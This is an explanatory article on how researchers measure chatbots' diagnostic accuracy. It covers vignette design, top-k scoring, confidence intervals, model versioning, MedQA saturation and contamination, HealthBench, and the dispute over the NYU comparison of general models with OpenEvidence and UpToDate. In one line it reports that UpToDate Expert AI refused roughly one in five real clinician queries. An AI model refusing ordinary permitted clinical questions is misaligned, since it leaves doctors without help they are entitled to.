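# Studies of chatbot diagnostic accuracy, and why their results go out of date

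## How a diagnosis test for a chatbot works

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that let people converse with such a model. Some people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with them, and some doctors try out their cases, so medical researchers have been measuring how often the answers are right. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, found 142 evaluations of these models in medicine from the first nine months of 2023 alone, though not all were about diagnosis. In 53 of them, researchers gave the model an exam and marked its answers against a key. In another 80, medical professionals judged what the model had written, and the remaining nine used both methods.

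The steps of a diagnosis test are easiest to see on a single patient. The one below is invented.

### One patient, from the clinic to the score

A 71-year-old woman has had a headache at her right temple for three weeks. Her scalp hurts when she brushes her hair, her jaw aches when she chews, and yesterday she lost sight in her right eye for a few minutes. A blood test shows marked inflammation. Some days later, a biopsy of the artery at her temple shows giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can quickly cause blindness unless treated with steroids.

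A vignette is a short case written for a test. Its reference standard is the diagnosis or action that the study counts as correct, which may come from a biopsy. Many researchers use published cases. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) used 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, an online reference for health professionals. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) used 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints them as puzzles for an expert to solve. Teaching cases usually show a disease in its typical form and puzzles usually do not, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. Published cases also carry a risk of contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers are in a model's training data or within reach of its web search.

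Next the researcher decides what information the model sees. If the woman's case included the biopsy result, the model could find the diagnosis in the text without having to work it out. For this reason, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* left the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later imaging and biopsy results out of its journal cases. Researchers can also release a case in stages. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* had the models rank possible diagnoses after the history and physical examination, again after basic laboratory and imaging results, and for complex cases once more after advanced studies. The information provided can change a model's accuracy. In *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation*, a test on children's radiology cases, Claude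 3.5 Sonnet listed the right diagnosis first in 64.6% of cases when it had only a written description of the images, and in 80.5% when it also had the child's clinical presentation.

In a stricter design, the model receives information only on request. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models this way, requiring them to request further facts one item per turn. Models that obtained more of the available facts scored better overall (a correlation of 0.69). A test that supplies the whole case at once cannot detect this relationship.

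A chatbot's score can also depend on the prompt, the instructions given with the case, so a score reported without its prompt is hard to interpret. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested three models on 36 MSD Manual cases, using a plain prompt and an elaborate one that added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. With the elaborate prompt, ChatGPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7% on choosing diagnostic tests but fell from 71.1% to 56.0% on listing possible diagnoses. These figures are based on about 25 cases at most, because the researchers set aside about 30% of the cases to use as examples, and few of their comparisons were statistically significant.

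For the woman with the headache, suppose the model returns this differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings:

1. Disorder of the jaw joint
2. Migraine
3. Temporal arteritis
4. Transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain or eye)
5. Trigeminal neuralgia

The same prompt may produce a different order of diagnoses each time, since chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness. Careful researchers therefore run each case several times. Rao and colleagues ran each of theirs three times, but 47 of the 62 exam-type evaluations that Lee and colleagues examined had no repeat runs.

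The next step is to compare the model's list with the reference standard. "Temporal arteritis" is an older name for giant cell arteritis, so a physician marks item 3 as correct, but a program that compares spellings would reject it. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives an example of a diagnosis that matches the published one clinically but is worded differently. If the model had written only "vasculitis", the family of diseases that includes giant cell arteritis, two graders might well disagree about whether to mark it correct. Some teams give this work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

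The last step, which many studies omit, is to give doctors the same cases, although the task is rarely identical. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, assessed simulated psychiatric interviews, and a panel of three expert trainers set the reference standard. GPT-5.1 ranked at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. The model was at a disadvantage because it had only transcripts, while the clinicians could see and hear the patient. But the comparison also favoured the model, because its answer was a majority vote of three runs and the researchers had picked it from ten models after it came out slightly ahead in two of the three scenarios.

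### Top-1 and top-k accuracy

Did the model get the woman's case right? That depends on how far down the list the grader reads. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis stands first. Top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first k. If r is the rank of the correct diagnosis in a case, and N is the number of cases, then

top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) / N

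In her case r = 3. The answer fails on top-1 and passes on top-3, top-5 and top-10, without a word of it changing.

The gap between the strict and lenient measures can be very large. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 214 of 392 case reports (54.6%) and included it in a list of ten in 340 (86.7%). LLaMA2, a much weaker model from Meta, also included it in its list of ten in 214 cases. So "54.6% accurate" describes both GPT-4 by the strict measure and LLaMA2 by the lenient one, and anyone who compares two studies without checking k, the number of listed diagnoses that count, could conclude that the models were equally accurate. The newer GPT-5.1 also tended to place the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of naming it as the main one, according to *Quality Evaluation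 of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for acute poisoning. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, Gemini lost points for doing the same.

The better measure depends on who reads the list. A doctor who wants a reminder of what she may have missed can use a correct third item. A patient who sees "disorder of the jaw joint" at the top may stop reading there. Labels also need checking, because the children's radiology study uses "top 3" for a different measure from the one defined above. Its score counts how many of the model's three diagnoses match any of three in the textbook.

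### Diagnosis, differential, tests and triage

The woman needs more than the name of her disease. Early on, while little is known, a doctor draws up the differential, a list of possible diseases. The doctor then chooses tests that would distinguish between them, here blood markers of inflammation and an ultrasound or biopsy of the artery, and makes the final diagnosis when the results are in. Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where, is part of every stage. A model could rank giant cell arteritis first and tell her to see her family doctor next week. That would be under-triage, advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, and she could lose the sight in one eye. A model that ranks the disease third but sends her to hospital today gives safer advice, despite its worse top-1 score.

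Researchers who mark these tasks separately find that a model's performance varies between them. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage*, a test on 40 vignettes of eye emergencies, Claude Opus 4.1 made the most correct diagnoses, ChatGPT-5 had the highest mean score for urgency and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest for management, although the margins were small. All three models that Chai and Zomorrodi tested were nearly perfect on the final diagnosis and weakest at choosing tests, partly because they had received the correct answers to every earlier step before making the final diagnosis. Across the 32 models that had to ask for the facts, diagnostic accuracy averaged 23 percentage points higher than the score for weighing the alternatives.

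Rao and colleagues found the starkest contrast when they took 21 models through their 29 vignettes step by step. The models seldom failed on the final diagnosis, but their failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, made the stronger claim that all the models failed more than 80% of the time.

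Differential diagnosis was the weakest task by either of the study's measures, but how weak it looks depends largely on the marking rule. The study used select-all-that-apply questions and counted an answer as a failure if it left out even one right option or included one wrong one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20, and so fails about 80% of such questions. The study's more lenient measure, which averages the proportion correct, gave overall accuracies between 0.81 and 0.90. On that measure, Claude 4.5 Opus did only 5 points worse on differentials than on choosing tests.

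### How much a small test can tell

Suppose the researcher collects 50 vignettes and the model gets 40 right, a score of 80%. Another 50 cases of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

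where p is the observed proportion, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50 this comes to (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. The model may be wrong in one case out of three or in one out of nine. With 400 right out of 500 the score is the same and the interval shrinks to about 76% to 83%.

Many published rankings are based on differences that could easily be due to chance. In the eye-emergency test, the three models diagnosed 35, 34 and 32 of the 40 cases correctly. The 95% interval for the top model runs from about 74% to 95%, which includes both of the other models' scores. Because all three models faced the same cases, they can be compared more precisely case by case, but this doesn't help much. Suppose Claude solved every case that Gemini solved, plus three more. If two equally good models differed on three cases, all three would favor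 the same model one time in four. Nearly two-thirds of the expert-rated evaluations in the review by Lee and colleagues were similarly small, with 50 queries or fewer.

Running a model repeatedly on the same cases shows how consistent its answers are, but it doesn't add patients to the sample. Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses, all to the same 29 vignettes. A confidence interval is also valid only if the cases are a random sample of the patients of interest, and teaching cases are not chosen at random.

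### What the name "ChatGPT" covers

A score applies to a model version, the exact release that the researchers tested. Developers give these releases dated labels such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. "ChatGPT" is a product name, and OpenAI keeps changing the models behind it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 7 October 2026 most paying subscribers have been getting GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and people on the free plan have been getting GPT-6 Luna, while the "Pro" reasoning option runs on GPT-6 Astra. Two people who ask ChatGPT about the same headache at the same time may therefore get answers from different models. Different names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

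A model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2025 the company moved GPT-4o's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, from November 2023 to June 2024. The later version may therefore have been trained on a case report from February 2024, which was published too late for the earlier one. OpenAI described GPT-5 at its release as a "single auto-switching system", so a researcher using the website might not control which component answered.

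The result also depends on the test's configuration, which includes the prompt, web search, other tools, the degree of randomness, and the reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Rao and colleagues left reasoning and web search off wherever they could, so they tested models in a weaker configuration than many users have. Settings can also change during a study. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. It also shortened the extended thinking time by mistake, and restored the extended time on 4 February. A study that ran through those weeks would have tested more than one configuration under the same model name.

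Developers eventually retire old versions of their models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on its standard programming interface on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, outside researchers will mostly be unable to rerun studies of those models in their original form.

### From GPT-3.5 to December 2026

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 on a model called GPT-3.5. According to endoflife.date, a community site that tracks software releases, GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model built to spend time reasoning before it answers. It then released o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available, are now GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-6.2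 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the Argon version of Gemini 4 on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Readers of any study of a chatbot's diagnoses need to know how much they can infer about a later model from one model's score at one date. The clearest evidence comes from giving successive models the same test. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* did this with 107 questions, on which neurology residents averaged 64.9%. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 53.3%, ChatGPT-4 68.2%, ChatGPT-4o 81.3% and ChatGPT-5 84.1%. The claim that ChatGPT does worse than neurology residents was therefore true only of ChatGPT-3.5. The last two models differed by three questions, which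 is well within chance, so ChatGPT-4o's score was a fair guide to ChatGPT-5's. On other tests, two models may score alike only because the test is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates the models.

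## Exam questions and health benchmarks that newer models have outgrown

### MedQA scores from 2022 to 2026

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US. A typical question describes a patient in about 117 words and offers four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. A program can mark the test simply by comparing the model's choices with the answer key.

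Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) kept revising *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* as new models came out, so the article's versions record the early scores. In the July 2022 version, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 46.0% with a plain prompt. By December 2022, Codex, a related model for writing computer code, had scored 60.2%, just above the pass mark of 60%, after they put five worked examples in the prompt and combined 100 answers to each question. By the time the article appeared in a journal in March 2024, its summary listed GPT-4 at 86.1%, Google's Med-PaLM 2 at 86.5% and human experts at 87.0%.

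Saab and colleagues at Google reported a score of 91.1% for their model Med-Gemini in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a sample of 500 questions. On 8 September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's model Darwin had scored 100%. The company makes a chatbot for doctors.

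| Date of result | Model | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | InstructGPT | 46.0% |
| December 2022 | Codex | 60.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% |
| September 2026 | Darwin | 100% |

The table is only a rough history because the configurations differ from row to row, but it does show that MedQA is now saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 13 of 500 questions and Darwin missed none. A gap that small may be due more to flaws in the answer key than to a difference in medical knowledge.

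### Mistakes in the answer key

Clinicians who reviewed MedQA for Saab and colleagues judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because they lacked necessary information, had a wrong answer in the key or could be read in more than one way.

Suppose that a test has 500 questions and that the key is wrong on 20 of them, or 4%. A doctor who answers every question correctly scores 480, or 96%. To score higher, she would have to make the same mistakes as the key. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the share of the other questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it picks the key's wrong answer. Then

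score = (1 − e)a + em

If 4% of the answer keys are wrong (e = 0.04), a model that answers 99% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 95.0%. A less accurate model that answers only 97% of the sound questions correctly scores higher, at 96.1%, if it matches three-quarters of the wrong keys.

A similar problem may already affect the top scores in the table. If 7.4% of Gemini's 500 questions were unfit, 37 questions were affected. Gemini missed only 13 questions, so it must have given the key's answer on at least 24 of the unfit ones. This doesn't prove that it had seen the key, since a question that lacks a detail can still have one option out of four that is clearly the most likely. But Darwin scored 100%, so it agreed with the key even where the key was wrong, unless OpenEvidence corrected the key first.

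### Contamination and how to test for it

A model can match a wrong answer key because the key was in its training data. MedQA was public by July 2022, when Liévin and colleagues were using it, so the developers of every current model could have collected its questions and answers from the web, deliberately or by accident. This contamination raises a model's score without making it better with new patients.

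Researchers can test for contamination by writing new questions. If human candidates find the new and old questions equally hard but a model does much worse on the new ones, memorised answers are a likely reason. Researchers can also compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. That works for journal cases, which have dates, but not for MedQA, because its questions are all older than current models.

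Another method is to change the answer options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025) took 68 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that had only learned to associate a question with certain words would no longer find those words among the options. All six models did worse, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because ruling out three plausible answers is harder than recognising a good one, even for a student who has never seen the question. The models that reason at length lost the least. Most models of late 2026 can reason this way, so their drop may not be the same size.

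Liévin and colleagues made a milder change by shuffling the answer options. InstructGPT chose some letters too often, regardless of which answers they labelled. This bias can distort any multiple-choice score, even without contamination.

### HealthBench

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of written conversations about health. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on another medical benchmark, welcomed it as a step beyond "saturated QA benchmarks". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

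Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the reply. The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, a checklist of what a good reply should contain or avoid. TechRound counts 48,562 criteria in all, each of which is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

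For the woman with the headache and the brief loss of sight, an invented rubric might look like this:

- Tells her to go to an emergency department today: +10
- Explains that the cause could threaten her sight: +7
- Asks whether she has had other symptoms, such as fever: +5
- Uses words that a layperson can follow: +3
- Suggests waiting to see whether the headache passes: −8

A reply can earn at most 25 points. One that tells her to go to hospital and explains the danger, but uses technical language and asks no question, earns 17 points, for a score of 0.68. If it also mentions taking painkillers and waiting a few days as an option, it loses 8 points and its score falls to 0.36. Neither score measures diagnostic accuracy, because a reply could score well without naming giant cell arteritis, and naming it could add little to the score.

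GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI compared these judgments with doctors' judgments, and they matched about as often as the doctors' judgments matched one another.

OpenAI also published two subsets, which AiNews describes. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and keeps only criteria that a majority of several doctors endorsed. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that the best models of the time handled badly. A chart from OpenAI gives these scores, in per cent:

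| Model | Full HealthBench | Consensus | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 91.5 | 7.9 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 31.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 came out about a year apart. The newer model, o3, scored 28 points higher on the full benchmark but only 4 points higher on Consensus, which was close to saturation from the start because GPT-4o already met most of the criteria.

HealthBench Hard scores are difficult to compare over time. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* lists GPT-5.6 Sol first among three models in June 2026, with a length-adjusted score of 33.1 and an unadjusted score of 31.1. That is no better than o3 in 2025. However, longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were short, averaging 1,751 characters, so the comparison may understate progress. The site does not record the test setup or who ran the test.

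In April 2026 OpenAI added *HealthBench Professional*, a harder test on clinicians' work that covers consultations about patients, documentation and medical research. Three or more doctors worked on each rubric, and OpenAI chose cases partly because they were difficult for its own best models. GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 (Onyeije, 2026). A reply of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points.

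That is more than the gap between most of the leading models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces the first results, in which GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, GPT-5.2 45.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians' replies scored 43.7. Running GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians raised its score by 10.9 points to 59.0, while the highest and lowest of those four models were only 4.3 points apart.

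OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that by June 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for free users, did about as well as its best reasoning models on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. Physicians also rated the model's replies above those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and web access but no AI. OpenAI uses the same network of doctors to improve ChatGPT's answers and to write criteria for judging them, so higher scores may partly reflect a closer fit to those doctors' preferences.

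### General chatbots against tools made for doctors

On 12 June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison that used both benchmarks. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues tested three general models: GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. They compared these with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Such products generally look up guidelines, papers or expert summaries and write their answers from what they find, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that Oermann's team wanted to know whether this improves the answers. The researchers had no programming interface for the specialised tools, so they typed in the questions by hand.

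The study used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real queries that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the real queries for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians judged each answer (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The benchmark scores below are from TechTarget, and the error counts are from The Medical Republic's *Ouch*.

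| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Errors flagged on real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 19 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | not given |

UpToDate refused roughly one in five real queries. Across the real queries, the general models did clearly better than the two specialised tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

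The general models came out ahead on all three tests, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. On MedQA, Claude, the weakest of the general models, beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 points, which is three questions out of 500 and well within chance. Gemini beat Claude by 36 questions, a much larger gap. On HealthBench, Claude led OpenEvidence by 14.4 points, too much for chance to explain, but a panel of three AI models marked the answers, and their marking may be unreliable. The scores also can't be compared with OpenAI's own, because the researchers used a different judge and only a tenth of the items.

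### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence called on the journal to retract the paper, mainly on the grounds of contamination. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the test questions and answers to "one that has made the active choice not to". In a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company showed how other models responded to common benchmark questions, as proof that the answers were in their training data. Such a demonstration can show that a model was trained on a question, but not how many points the model gained from this or whether it would have answered correctly anyway.

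The company also objected to HealthBench, saying an answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, said the AI judges "tend to reward family resemblance".

The journal's reviewers had noticed part of the problem. They wrote that the design of the benchmarks, the scoring norms and the tuning of the models "share institutional and methodological lineage", and the authors responded by adding the 100 real queries. Those queries were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on them, and they test for contamination in the same way that new questions do. The general models still came out ahead, so memorised answers can't fully explain their lead.

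The real queries also have weaknesses. OpenEvidence complained that the paper did not explain how they were selected, and UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it. Doctors had also written the queries for a GPT-based chatbot, so they may be skewed towards questions that suit one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that an overall ranking favours fluent, conversational models. But she and Adam Rodman, a physician who was also not involved, found the real queries the most compelling part of the paper.

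OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, because NYU was building its own medical AI and had asked for access to OpenEvidence's model, a request the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules.

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers, and less than two weeks later they released a comparison with the opposite result. In this study, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users and 187 from HealthBench. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five criteria, including accuracy. On the users' questions, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 to 39 percentage points. None of the researchers worked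 for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied its users' questions, helped to collect the data and paid the physicians.

Feng told Palmer that the choice of questions and how answers were judged might explain the disagreement, and Oermann noted that her questions were much longer than his. Length can't fully explain it, because OpenEvidence also did better on the HealthBench questions. The judging criteria probably contributed, because two of them, source quality and verifiability, suit a tool that cites medical literature. A third group, ARISE, measured harm on questions from real requests for specialist advice. In its July 2026 results, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. These studies make it hard to claim that either kind of system gives better answers in general.

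OpenEvidence's use of exam scores is inconsistent with its criticism of them. Kucharski points out that it announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in the summer of 2025. Darwin's perfect score on MedQA came in September 2026, about three months after the company dismissed other models' results on that benchmark as contaminated.

### Which conclusions depend on the versions

The physician Vinay Prasad argued in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* that the paper he was discussing was "already obsolete" by June, because the researchers had run their tests in the autumn of 2025 and most recently in February 2026. He thinks academic publishing is too slow to study these products at all.

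His dates are right, but the team was quicker than a reader would guess from them. It submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, before any of the three general models had come out, so it must have tested these newer versions during peer review. The evaluation lag, from the release of the newest model tested to publication, was therefore only about four months. Even so, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 before the paper appeared.

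The ranking of the three general models depends more on their versions than any other result does. It changed even between tests in the study, with Gemini leading on MedQA and GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, and it is not a sound basis for choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. UpToDate's refusal rate can also go out of date quickly, because the company can change it with a new instruction to the model.

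The general models' lead over the specialised tools depends on which versions are compared. Feng's group found the reverse, but newer general models are unlikely to be the reason, since two of the three it tested were newer than those in the NYU study and the third was the same version of Gemini. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't disclose its underlying models or how it trains them.

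Other conclusions still apply to newer models. The NYU study found that a tool that answers from selected medical literature sometimes gave worse answers than a general chatbot to questions real doctors had asked. Newer versions may do this less often, but the finding still shows that retrieval doesn't guarantee a better answer. The criticisms of MedQA have grown stronger since February 2026, because as scores approach 100%, the remaining differences depend more on errors in the answer key and on what was in the models' training data.

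## Written cases tested again on newer models

Researchers can test a new model on the same written cases as an old one to see what has changed. One team gave three later models 48 vignettes from a study of GPT-3 and kept the original scoring. Another team reused the teaching cases on which it had tested ChatGPT in 2023, but changed how it marked the answers, which makes its two studies harder to compare.

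### From GPT-3 to the models of 2024

Levine and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on 48 vignettes of common and severe conditions and compared it with 21 primary care physicians and 5,000 laypeople who could search the internet. Their article appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, and its results were out of date before the year ended. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, published that December, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) gave the same vignettes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had come out in June, so the evaluation lag was a little under six months.

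Each model first suggested possible diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, then reviewed that reasoning and ranked the three most likely. For triage, it received the vignette again with its three diagnoses and judged how soon the patient needed care. The researchers classed going to an emergency department or seeing a doctor within a day as urgent, and seeing a doctor within a week or treating oneself as not urgent.

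| Model | Top-1 | Top-3 | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31/48 | 42/48 | 34/48 |
| GPT-4o | 45/48 | 47/48 | 44/48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46/48 | 48/48 | 45/48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34/48 | 47/48 | 44/48 |
| The three later models together | 125/144 | 142/144 | 133/144 |

The conclusion about triage changed the most. GPT-3 was right in 71% of cases, about as often as the laypeople with a search engine (74%) and far less often than the physicians (91%). The three later models reached 92%, so the conclusion that a chatbot triages no better than those laypeople did not apply to any of them, at least on these vignettes.

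The 144 answers in the last row of the table come from three models on the same 48 cases, so they carry less information than answers about 144 different patients would. If one case is misleading, all three models may get it wrong, which counts as three errors. The 11 triage errors could therefore come from as few as four cases.

Combining the models' results also hides how much they differed. The combined top-1 accuracy is 87%, but GPT-4o scored 94%, Claude 96% and Gemini 71%. Gemini put the right disease first in three more cases than GPT-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini usually listed the right disease, doing so in 47 cases, but in 13 of those it ranked another disease higher.

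Top-3 accuracy on these vignettes can hardly rise further, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all 48 right. Even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100%, which includes the physicians' 95.6%, so no model could show on this measure that it was better than the physicians. Triage accuracy has a little more room to improve, but the scoring is coarse. For the woman with the headache and the brief loss of sight, "see a doctor tomorrow" and "go to hospital now" would both count as urgent. The later models' most common triage error was to overestimate urgency, which is safer than underestimating it but sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

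Some of the gain over GPT-3 may come from the elaborate prompting, and some from contamination, because the vignettes were public. Sorich and colleagues also had the three models read one another's analyses and revise their answers, and a fourth model then picked out the majority view. This raised top-1 accuracy from the combined 87% to 47 out of 48, only one case more than Claude got right alone.

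### The Mass General Brigham cases, 2023 and 2026

*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, on all 36 cases then in the MSD Manual. ChatGPT got 71.7% of the decisions right overall, with 60.3% for differential diagnosis and 76.9% for final diagnosis. The article appeared in August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out.

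For the 2026 study, Rao and colleagues took their 29 cases from the manual's January 2025 update. During 2025 they tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The oldest was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.0 Flash, from December 2025. The article came out on 13 April 2026, about four months after the newest model.

In both studies, the models received each case in stages. A model was first given the patient's symptoms and examination findings, and listed the conditions that remained possible. It then chose tests, received the results, gave a final diagnosis and answered questions about treatment. In the 2026 study, each new request to a model's programming interface included the whole conversation so far, so the model's earlier mistakes remained in its input.

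Marc Succi, the senior author, says in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the model "has to order its own lab test" and then receives information based on those tests. But the manual fixes the sequence in advance. According to Mass General Brigham, a model that failed the differential diagnosis still received the information for the next stage. It could overlook a disease at the start and recognise it later from the results of tests it might never have ordered.

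### The scoring rule behind the 80% failure rate

News reports of the 2026 study contrasted the failure rate of more than 80% on differential diagnoses with the success rate of more than 90% on final diagnoses. The difference is partly due to how the answers were marked.

Suppose the woman with the headache were one of the cases, and the first question asked which of eight conditions could explain her symptoms.

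| Option | Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Giant cell arteritis | Yes | Yes |
| Transient ischaemic attack | Yes | Yes |
| Migraine | Yes | Yes |
| Disorder of the jaw joint | Yes | Yes |
| Acute glaucoma | Yes | **No** |
| Meningitis | No | No |
| Concussion | No | No |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | No | No |

The model is right about seven of the eight options. It scores 88% if each correct decision earns a point, as in 2023, but zero under the all-or-nothing rule. If it later picks giant cell arteritis as the one final diagnosis, it scores 100% under either rule. The size of the gap between the two scores therefore depends on the scoring rule.

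A fair comparison uses one rule for both tasks. HealthDay (2026) reports that under the strict rule, the failure rate was above 80% for differential diagnoses and below 40% for final diagnoses. The 90% figure therefore probably comes from the more lenient measure, the average proportion correct. On that measure, the gap between the two tasks was about 21 percentage points, much smaller than it appears from the figures in the news.

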